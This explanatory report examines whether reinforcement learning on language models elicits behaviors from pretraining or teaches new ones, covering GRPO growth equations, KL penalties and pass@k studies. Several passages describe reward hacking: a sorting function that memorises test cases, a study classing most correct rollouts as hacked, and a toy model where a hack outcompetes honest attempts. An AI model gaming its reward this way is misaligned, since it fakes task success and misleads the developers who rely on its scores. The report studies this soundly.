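# Whether reinforcement learning mostly elicits behaviors that language models already acquired in pretraining

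## What would it mean for training to elicit a behavior instead of teaching it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers change how the model behaves so that it follows instructions, solves problems or carries out tasks with tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and an update to the model makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

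Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches behaviors or elicits them. Training teaches a behavior if the model could not do it before, and elicits it if earlier training had already supplied the behavior and the reward only made it more frequent. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas the barrier to teaching a capability the model lacks is higher and more predictable.

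### How the training works

The dispute centers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Training starts from a base model, meaning the model before the reinforcement learning begins. At each step, the model receives prompts, such as competition problems with known answers, and generates several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each. A verifier then scores every rollout. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known solution, and for programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Training tries to maximize the average reward without showing the model any worked solutions.

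Many of the experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and assigns it an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If eight pass and eight fail, the advantages are +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing larger advantages for questions that nearly all or almost none of the rollouts solve. When all 16 fail, every reward equals the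 mean, so every advantage is zero and the group does nothing to make a correct answer more likely. Many implementations also penalize the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses also grew longer and contained more checking and reconsidering, and the company concluded that advanced reasoning patterns had emerged from the training. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found backtracking and verification in base models too. The fivefold rise in accuracy could come from teaching new behaviors or eliciting existing ones, because accuracy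 on a single attempt measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it could have succeeded before training.

A verifier checks a stand-in for what the developer wants, so it can accept output the developer does not want. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the verifier runs the function on five particular lists. A program that stores the five sorted lists and returns the matching one passes every test but cannot sort any other list. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check without doing the intended task. The term does not imply intent, since a hack may first appear by accident, and GRPO will reinforce it just as it would reinforce a real sorting function. A hack also does not have to originate in reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) classed 96.7 percent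 of 239 rollouts with correct answers as reward-hacked and found the same pattern in the base model.

### Three senses of "latent"

Whether training elicits a behavior or teaches it depends on what counts as the model already having that behavior. The loosest test is whether the model gives the behavior a nonzero probability, but almost any text passes, so this test can't separate eliciting from teaching. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Invisible Leash*. A language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every finite text that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives positive probability to a correct solution to a hard olympiad problem, and also to every wrong solution of the same length. Few people would call advanced reasoning latent in GPT-2, and Wu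 and colleagues think it unlikely that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could unlock it there.

A stricter test is whether the behavior appears within a realistic number of samples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) builds on this idea, using the term "accessible support" for the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce under finite budgets. The paper defines elicitation as reweighting behaviors within this set and creation as changing the set.

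This test requires choosing how many times to sample the model. If one rollout succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Yue and colleagues regard 128 or 1,024 samples per problem as realistic, while Wu and colleagues use as many as 16,384 on some tasks. Using far fewer samples can be misleading. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model had failed all eight of its initial attempts. During training, the share that the model had solved at least once rose to about 65 percent. This doesn't show that the model was unable to solve those problems at the start, because a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 92 percent of the time.

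Under the remaining test, a behavior is latent if the model has the primitive skills it requires and modest training can combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates "primitive coverage", the extent to which a model can execute each step of a solution when told which step to take, from "full-solution support", which is roughly the sampling test just described.

Two hypothetical solutions show how much the answer depends on the definition of eliciting. The base model samples solution A once in 1,000 tries. The model can reliably perform each step of solution B separately, but it has never combined them in a sample.

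| Test for "latent" | Solution A: sampled once in 1,000 tries | Solution B: steps known, never combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero probability | Latent | Latent |
| Appears within a stated number of samples | Chance of seeing it: 2% in 16 samples, 12% in 128, 64% in 1,024 | Not latent at any budget tried |
| Parts present, and modest training combines them | Latent, provided the parts also work separately | Depends on the training |

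Qu built a small version of solution B. He trained three small language models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string one place to the left and adding three to its first digit. All three learned both operations almost perfectly, but none was trained to combine them. On 150 new problems that required both, every model failed all 64 attempts at each problem. Qu then applied the same GRPO procedure to each model. Two stayed at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48 percent with a single attempt per problem.

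A likely reason is that Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples before reinforcement learning began, according to its training logs. So the one model that improved could already produce the combination occasionally, though on different problems from those in the test. The two other models began to succeed occasionally only after training on 100 worked examples of mixed problems. GRPO then raised single-attempt success from 6 to 45 percent in one and from 5 to 31 percent in the other. Whether 100 examples count as "modest training" is partly a matter of convention, so anyone who claims that a behavior was latent in its parts has to specify what training brought it out.

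Donoway and colleagues quantify this distinction by measuring how much reusable information a model absorbs during training. They add up the model's prediction error on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the error the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. If the right rule is already among a few candidates in the model, one example may be enough to select it, while a task with many missing components requires examples of each. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from given answers, and relies on toy models, so it does not measure what happens in RLVR. Still, it gives a reason not to rely on scores from before training, which can be identical whether a capability is latent or absent.

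For reinforcement learning, the relevant number of samples is the total drawn over the whole training run, which can be far larger than the number drawn in an evaluation. A group of 16 rollouts contains solution A about 1.6 percent of the time. If every question in a run of R1-Zero's size had that success rate, a group with a success would appear roughly once every two steps. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) treats the expected number of such groups as the deciding factor. In its artificial task, reinforcement learning only strengthened the model's existing tendency when this number was below a certain threshold, but above the threshold it found a new action and extended it across rules. The threshold comes from one task and one family of algorithms, and the fitted relationship did not predict results for new model sizes.

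### A weak claim and a strong one

On the sharpening view, reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability toward outputs that the base model could already sample. The usual evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) defines sharpening as pass@1 rising while pass@k at larger k changes little or falls.

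The weak form of the view is that most of the gain from today's reinforcement learning comes from reweighting responses the model could already produce. Shao and colleagues, who introduced GRPO in 2024, found that their training improved majority-vote accuracy but left pass@k unchanged. They suggested that it had promoted correct responses already among the model's top candidates. The weak form concerns proportions and present methods, so some exceptions are consistent with it. For instance, Wu and colleagues report that newly solved problems made up at most 2 percent of the trained models' successes in six comparisons.

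In its strong form, the elicitation claim is that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can reach. Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of the trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model", but they confine this to current methods and expect that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might lift the limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it more bluntly: "RL sharpens. It does not expand." That conclusion rests on a roughly three-dollar experiment on one model with 14 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

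The weak form would be less plausible if, when both models had the same large sampling budget, a substantial share of the trained model's successes were on problems the base model never solved. It would also be less plausible if no method of selecting among the base model's outputs could recover most of the gain. The strong form could be refuted by a single replicated case in which a behavior became reliable through reinforcement learning even though the base model never produced it within a budget as large as the training run's. Even then, repeated failures only put an upper limit on the base model's success rate. After 1,024 failures on a problem, a success rate of 0.3 percent remains plausible.

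If "reach" meant nonzero probability, no observation could refute the strong form, which is a good reason to define the word differently. The kind of reward also matters. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a reward with partial credit for near misses can teach a model outputs that initially had negligible probability, while an all-or-nothing reward fails. This is evidence against the strong form as a claim about reinforcement learning in general. A defender could still hold it for all-or-nothing rewards, arguing that partial credit gives the model information about the target that an all-or-nothing reward does not.

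The word "base" is also ambiguous. This report is about whether behaviors date from pretraining, but most experiments compare a trained model with whatever model entered the reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues' main comparison starts from a model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so a behavior in that model may well have come from R1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* proposes that sharpening appears partly because supervised fine-tuning has already exposed the model to solutions of the same questions. In its experiments, applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Thirty-two samples are too few to show that the checkpoint lacked the new solutions, but the result suggests that the outcome depends on which earlier stage of training the starting model comes from.

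### Two facts about flawed rewards

Researchers hope that the sharpening view can also explain how models respond to mistakes in the reward. RLVR often works even when the verifier is noisy, meaning that its rewards track correctness but are sometimes wrong. Some noise is hard to avoid. Shao and colleagues noted that about 20 percent of the labels in a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps were still incorrect. Random rewards, which have no correlation with correctness, are a more extreme case. Clay and colleagues recount an earlier finding that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks after training with them.

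With both noisy rewards and reward hacking, the verifier rewards outputs that don't deserve it. Training often continues toward correct answers despite noise, but a hack can quickly take over a run and turn it toward the error. Li and Liu argue that a rare output can suddenly become common once its advantage in reward outweighs its initial rarity, and their argument applies to a hack as much as to a correct proof. DeepSeek met a version of this problem when it trained R1 against a learned model of human preferences. It used that reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because more steps risked hacking.

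## How does reinforcement learning make a rare behavior common?

Reinforcement learning makes a behavior common through a feedback loop. The model samples the behavior, the update makes it more likely, and the next batch of rollouts contains more of it. The speed of the loop depends mainly on how likely the behavior is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives.

### The growth equations

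Suppose a model responds to a prompt with a certain behavior with probability p and does something else otherwise. The mathematics is simpler in log-odds:

z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If a behavior has probability p, its log-odds are z = ln(p/(1 − p)). When p is one half, z is 0, and when p is one in 1,000, z is about −6.9. Training adjusts the internal scores that the model converts into probabilities, so it acts on quantities like z rather than directly on p. A small rise in z increases p by about p(1 − p) times that rise.

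The reward gap is the average reward for rollouts with the behavior minus the average for rollouts without it. The model's overall average reward is then the average without the behavior plus p times the gap, and its slope with respect to z is the gap times p(1 − p). A plain policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, moves z along this slope:

change in z per step = learning rate × reward gap × p(1 − p)

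The factor p appears because the model has to produce the behavior before an update can reinforce it. The factor 1 − p appears because the update compares rollouts, and when nearly all of them show the behavior, few are left to compare them with. Verifier errors usually narrow the gap, which slows growth but doesn't reverse it as long as the gap stays positive.

Converting from z back to probability introduces a second factor of p(1 − p), so a rare behavior's probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to p². Growth therefore starts slowly and accelerates as p increases, and a behavior that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common.

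GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the growth rate. If the behavior alone earns the reward, that standard deviation is the gap times √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. The gap cancels, leaving:

change in z per step = learning rate × √(p(1 − p))

Davis and Recht show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) that the plain method maximizes p, the probability of a correct answer, while an idealized GRPO maximizes the arcsine of the square root of p. Both quantities peak when the model is always right, but the arcsine curve is steeper near zero. When p is small, its square root is much larger than p, about 100 times larger at p = 0.0001.

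However, the square-root law exaggerates how much GRPO helps rare behaviors, because real groups are small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact average update for a group of any size. When a group of G rollouts almost never contains more than one success, the average update is about p × √(G − 1). For groups of 16, that is 3.9 times p, so the update is proportional to p again. At p = 0.0009, the square-root law overstates this update more than eightfold.

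The table applies these equations to a behavior that starts at 0.1 percent. Time is in arbitrary units, and every column uses the same learning rate and a reward gap of 1.

| Probability reached | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 905 | 43 | 236 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 58 | 263 |
| 50% | 1,013 | 63 | 269 |
| 90% | 1,026 | 68 | 274 |

With groups of 16, the behavior takes 236 units to rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, but only 11 to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The average reward would stay nearly flat for a long time and then jump, even though the update rule never changed. A sudden rise in reward is therefore not evidence that the model has just acquired a new behavior.

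The square-root law also assumes that only the new behavior earns the reward. If the model already solves a problem half the time by other methods, the standard deviation of the reward stays near 0.5 while the new behavior is rare, and growth in z is again proportional to p(1 − p).

Bay and Yearick checked their equations by simulating 6,000 prompts for 150 steps with groups of eight. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the same method without the division. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that language models behave this way.

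### What training never samples

If a behavior has probability p in each rollout, the chance that it never appears in a group of G rollouts is (1 − p)^G, and GRPO can't directly reinforce a behavior that doesn't appear in the group. An illustrative run with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt produces 4,096 rollouts per step. The calculation assumes that the behavior is equally likely on every prompt.

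If p = 0.0009, 98.6 percent of groups miss the behavior, but a whole step still contains about 3.7 instances on average, and only about one step in 40 has none. The loop can therefore begin almost immediately. If p = 0.000001, an instance appears about once every 244 steps. GRPO reinforces a lone success strongly, but the next one may not appear for hundreds of steps. Whether the behavior becomes common depends on how far those few updates raise its probability, and on whether updates from other rollouts lower it again in the meantime.

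R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million rollouts. If probabilities had stayed fixed, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given rollout would have appeared about five times, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably never have appeared.

Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can generate correct answers, no version of the policy gradient can make progress. This is the best theoretical argument for the sharpening view. But the argument applies to the model at each step of training, not just at the start. A behavior too rare to sample at step 1 can become common enough to sample by step 1,000 if other updates make it more likely.

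Even a correct behavior can lose probability when it doesn't appear in a group of sampled rollouts. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 1 percent of all its rollouts solve it by an unusual method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but no example of the unusual method. In this case, the chance is 49 percent for groups of two, 92 percent for groups of eight, 85 percent for groups of 16 and 8 percent for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update because their answers are all right or all wrong, and very large ones usually include the unusual method. Groups of the sizes people commonly use often produce an update without it. That update favors the common methods, and because probabilities must sum to 1, the unusual method can become less likely.

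Plyusov and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated in a small subset of the correct actions. They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight answers, giving less weight to groups in which most answers were right. Average pass@256 on mathematics was 70.3 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for ordinary GRPO. This fits the proposed mechanism, although the reweighting also changes other aspects of training.

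### When several behaviors earn the reward

The same feedback loop amplifies small differences in probability between behaviors that earn equal reward. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects its alignment, analyzes this case in a toy model. Under a plain policy gradient, each behavior's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Two behaviors with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the more common one gets the larger update and its lead grows. Geodesic calls these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and proves that, without sampling noise, the ratio of the more common behavior's probability to the other's keeps rising as long as some worse behavior remains.

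With a finite number of rollouts, even two behaviors that start out equally common tend to diverge. One happens to appear more often in the first few steps, and training then amplifies the difference. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce this effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a habit common because it was slightly more frequent at the start, even though the reward does not depend on it.

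A higher reward can eventually overturn such a lead. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80 percent of the problems, while a hack always earns 1. If the two start out equally likely, the hack takes over. If the hack starts out much rarer, the model first learns to make honest attempts. Once honest attempts dominate, the average reward is about 0.8, so the hack still has an advantage of 0.2 and keeps becoming more common. In the version without sampling noise, a lower starting probability delays the hack's takeover but doesn't prevent it.

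### Where a penalty stops the growth

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the trained model's probability for an output and the base model's. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one output to another brings no gain. This requires the quantity

reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ base probability)

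to be the same for every output. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The penalized optimum reweights the base model's outputs without adding new ones. It multiplies each base probability by a positive factor, so an output that starts at exactly zero stays there. It also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs with the same reward. The rich-get-richer effect therefore comes from the path training takes, not from the optimum itself.

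With a pass-or-fail reward, the log-odds of success rise by exactly 1/β. If β = 0.1, a success rate of 0.0009 becomes 95 percent, while a rate of 0.000001 becomes only 2.2 percent. But in practice β is often much smaller. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) gives 0.001 as a typical value. This would raise the log-odds by 1,000, which is enough to make a behavior with a base probability of 1 in 10^100 nearly certain.

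The formula supports the sharpening view less than it may appear to, because almost no output starts with a probability of exactly zero, and a small penalty allows enormous changes in probability. In practice, sampling limits what training can change, since a run with finite rollouts may never get near the optimum.

GRPO's optimum is slightly different, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that changes as the model improves. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that under mild assumptions, repeated GRPO updates bring the success rate to a fixed point above the base model's rate. At that point, the log-odds have risen by about 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), which is never much less than 2/β. The proof requires a base success rate above zero and assumes the model can represent any set of probabilities.

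### What the equations leave out

The growth equations give each behavior its own adjustable score, but in a neural network all outputs depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one output changes the probability of others. To a first approximation, the size of this effect on another output depends on how closely the parameter changes that favor it match those that favor the reinforced output. The other output becomes more likely if the two sets of changes point in similar directions, even if the model never sampled it, and less likely if they point in opposite directions.

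In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this effect as "data co-influence", or how much training on some data affects performance on other data. They identify strong co-influence as one of two conditions for effective reinforcement learning. The effect also extends to traits that the reward does not target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with an equation from evolutionary genetics, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring what makes traits spread.

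Reinforcement learning cannot directly reinforce a behavior that the model never samples, but it might still produce that behavior indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters across problems. Training on easy problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one until the model begins to sample correct solutions, which training can then reinforce directly. How often this happens has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the equations.

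### Testing the picture with known pretraining data

Most experiments start from models whose pretraining data is secret, which makes it hard to tell where a behavior came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked math solutions, each in a recognizable style. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The team then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted how often each style appeared.

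In every mixture, the model converged on one style from its pretraining and largely abandoned the others. In the main example, this happened within the first pass over the training problems, at the same time as the largest rise in accuracy. Most runs used an older algorithm, PPO, but GRPO produced the same pattern less stably. A tenfold larger penalty for diverging from the base model preserved some ordinary-language solutions, as expected from the penalized optimum.

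The equations are worse at predicting which style will dominate. Usually the style that was most accurate at the start took over. In one small model, 62 percent of the initial solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style, yet TinyGSM took over. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and overall accuracy fell. In a larger model, ordinary-language solutions came to dominate even though they were the least common at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM solutions.

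These exceptions are hard to explain if each style's success rate is fixed. Accuracy may instead change during training, so the most accurate style at the start is not always the one that can improve most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model favors ordinary language because it has a greater capacity to answer correctly that way.

Their results also show improvement on problems not used in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter model with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 in its pretraining data improved from 33.4 to 43.6 percent on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, after reinforcement learning only on GSM8K. A natural explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to solve both kinds of problems. But the pretraining data already included synthetic problems resembling those in MATH-500, so the gain does not show that reinforcement learning created a new skill.

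### Does training change the choice of method or the skill in using it?

Chen and colleagues tested a more specific version of this idea, in which a model first selects a reasoning pattern and then carries it out. They used arithmetic puzzles, long calculations and difficult competition problems. They identified the patterns in the responses using fixed rules for the long calculations and another language model for the other tasks. To measure how well each pattern worked, they gave the model the opening of a response that followed the pattern and let it finish.

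After reinforcement learning, the models used the more successful patterns more often. A given pattern's success rate often changed little, most clearly in a puzzle where the model adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), the later version of the study, describes these success rates as relatively stable and adds that training mainly changes a small set of critical tokens. On this account, a model improves largely by choosing better among methods it already has.

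The study's theory also explains why training can be slow. A pattern becomes more common only if its success rate exceeds the model's current average. If only the best pattern exceeds that average, training converges on it quickly. If the second-best pattern also exceeds it and is much more common than the best, both grow at the expense of weaker patterns, and the second-best may account for most of the early growth. In one example, the best pattern starts at a frequency of 5 percent and the second-best at 70 percent, so the model improves for a long time before it settles on the best pattern. The proof assumes that each pattern's success rate stays fixed.

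That assumption does not always hold. In their full results, Chen and colleagues report only that success rates "sometimes" remain consistent, and Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose even in a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, which had just one style to choose from. A defender of the selection account could reply that TinyGSM solutions contain finer patterns and that training selected among those. But the defender would need to define those patterns before looking at the results, because otherwise any improvement in carrying out a method can be redescribed as a better choice among smaller methods.

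## What do pass@k comparisons of base and trained models show?

If reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model chooses among methods it already has, the base model should solve the same problems when given more attempts. Researchers test this by comparing the pass@k of the base and trained models as k increases. In the best-known comparison, base models caught up with their trained versions and then overtook them. Later studies have found the same pattern in some models but not in others. They also show that a trained model can fall behind its base model at large k even if it has learned to solve new problems.

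### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the average, over all the problems in a benchmark, of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each succeeds with probability p. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n answers per problem, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. The standard estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. For example, if one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula would give 0.44, and estimates of that kind are too low on average.

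A benchmark with two problems shows how a trained model can beat its base model at k = 1 and lose to it at k = 256. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 30 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 80 percent but lowers the second to 0.01 percent.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
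| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The base model's pass@k first exceeds the trained model's at k = 7. With more attempts, its lower success rate on the first problem matters less, and it still has a realistic chance of solving the second.

### The original comparison

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions of these models that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and a second set of mathematics problems. They tested the models on six benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to AIME, and drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem.

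The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also fell behind as k increased. The team found similar trends in programming, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in visual mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on geometry problems.

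The trained models also solved few problems that the base models did not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model to check whether the base model could have written them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. The team concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such solutions.

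This is weak evidence, partly because the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Averaging over tokens can also hide a rare but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole solution becomes 10,000 times less likely than if that token were certain, but its perplexity rises by only about 1 percent.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows each algorithm's results on 821 other problems from the same collection, along with results for two later checkpoints of the GRPO run.

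| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues emphasize that the algorithms perform similarly and that even the best one's pass@1 is more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. They treat the base model's score as a ceiling that better training could approach. But the table gives less support to the claim that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Three of the six algorithms slightly exceeded the base model at k = 256, and on the easier MATH-500 benchmark all six did. The clearest loss came with longer GRPO training, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points between steps 150 and 450 while pass@1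 rose by 3.2.

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of the original at every k, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning. The sharpening view predicts this difference, because distillation supplies solutions from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses only the model's own. However, the distilled and reinforcement-trained models did not learn from matched data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

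### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection to these results is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, which become more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but they can reach a correct number through reasoning that contains errors.

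Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The measure uses the pass@k formula but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also accurate and complete. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the team had another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judge each one several times. They tried accepting the reasoning if at least one verdict, a majority, or all of them approved it.

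They applied the measure to DAPO-32B and its base model, which Yue and colleagues had also tested. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up again. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, because the base model soon produced valid solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because DAPO-32B had trained only on math problems with whole-number answers.

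If the judge's verdicts are correct, there are AIME problems that the trained model solves properly and the base model rarely or never solves properly in 1,024 attempts. That would be evidence against the sharpening view at that number of attempts. But the judge's standard may favor the trained model, because a base model's solution that skips steps fails the completeness requirement even if every step it includes is correct. Each AIME year also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

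Manual checks by Yue and colleagues provide good evidence that base models can reason their way to rare successes on easier problems. On GSM8K, the checks covered problems that a model solved at least once but on fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The trained model also had 25, with valid reasoning for 23. For visual mathematics, the count was seven of eight for both models.

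Yue and colleagues' checks of the models' reasoning are less informative about the exams on which Wen and colleagues found a gap. For AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing out its reasoning. Among the hard problems that remained, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case with skipped steps, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are too small to show whether the base model is worse at valid reasoning on AIME.

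A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so the base models' lead on programming benchmarks is hard to attribute to guessing. Guessing probably explains part of their success at large k on AIME, but not the whole pattern across benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO with large groups makes valid reasoning more likely on the training problems if valid reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. This shows how a reward based only on answers can improve reasoning. It is also compatible with the sharpening view, because the model must already produce some valid reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

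### Can a model gain new abilities and still fall behind?

Even with perfect scoring, comparing pass@k shows only the net change in the number of problems a model solves. If a model solves ten new problems after training but fails 20 it used to solve, its pass@k falls despite the ten gains.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, counted gains and losses separately. One comparison used DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning after it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Yang drew 128 answers from this model and 128 from its base model on each of 1,060 competition problems. The trained model solved about 12 problems that the base model did not, but it failed to solve 33 that the base model did, so its pass@128 was 2 points lower.

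Chance can produce both gains and losses. A model that fails 128 times could still have a success rate of 2.3 percent, so the base model might have solved the 12 new problems with more attempts. But if the two models had the same success rates, gains and losses should roughly balance. There were more losses than gains, which is better evidence of a real decline than the 12 gains are of new ability.

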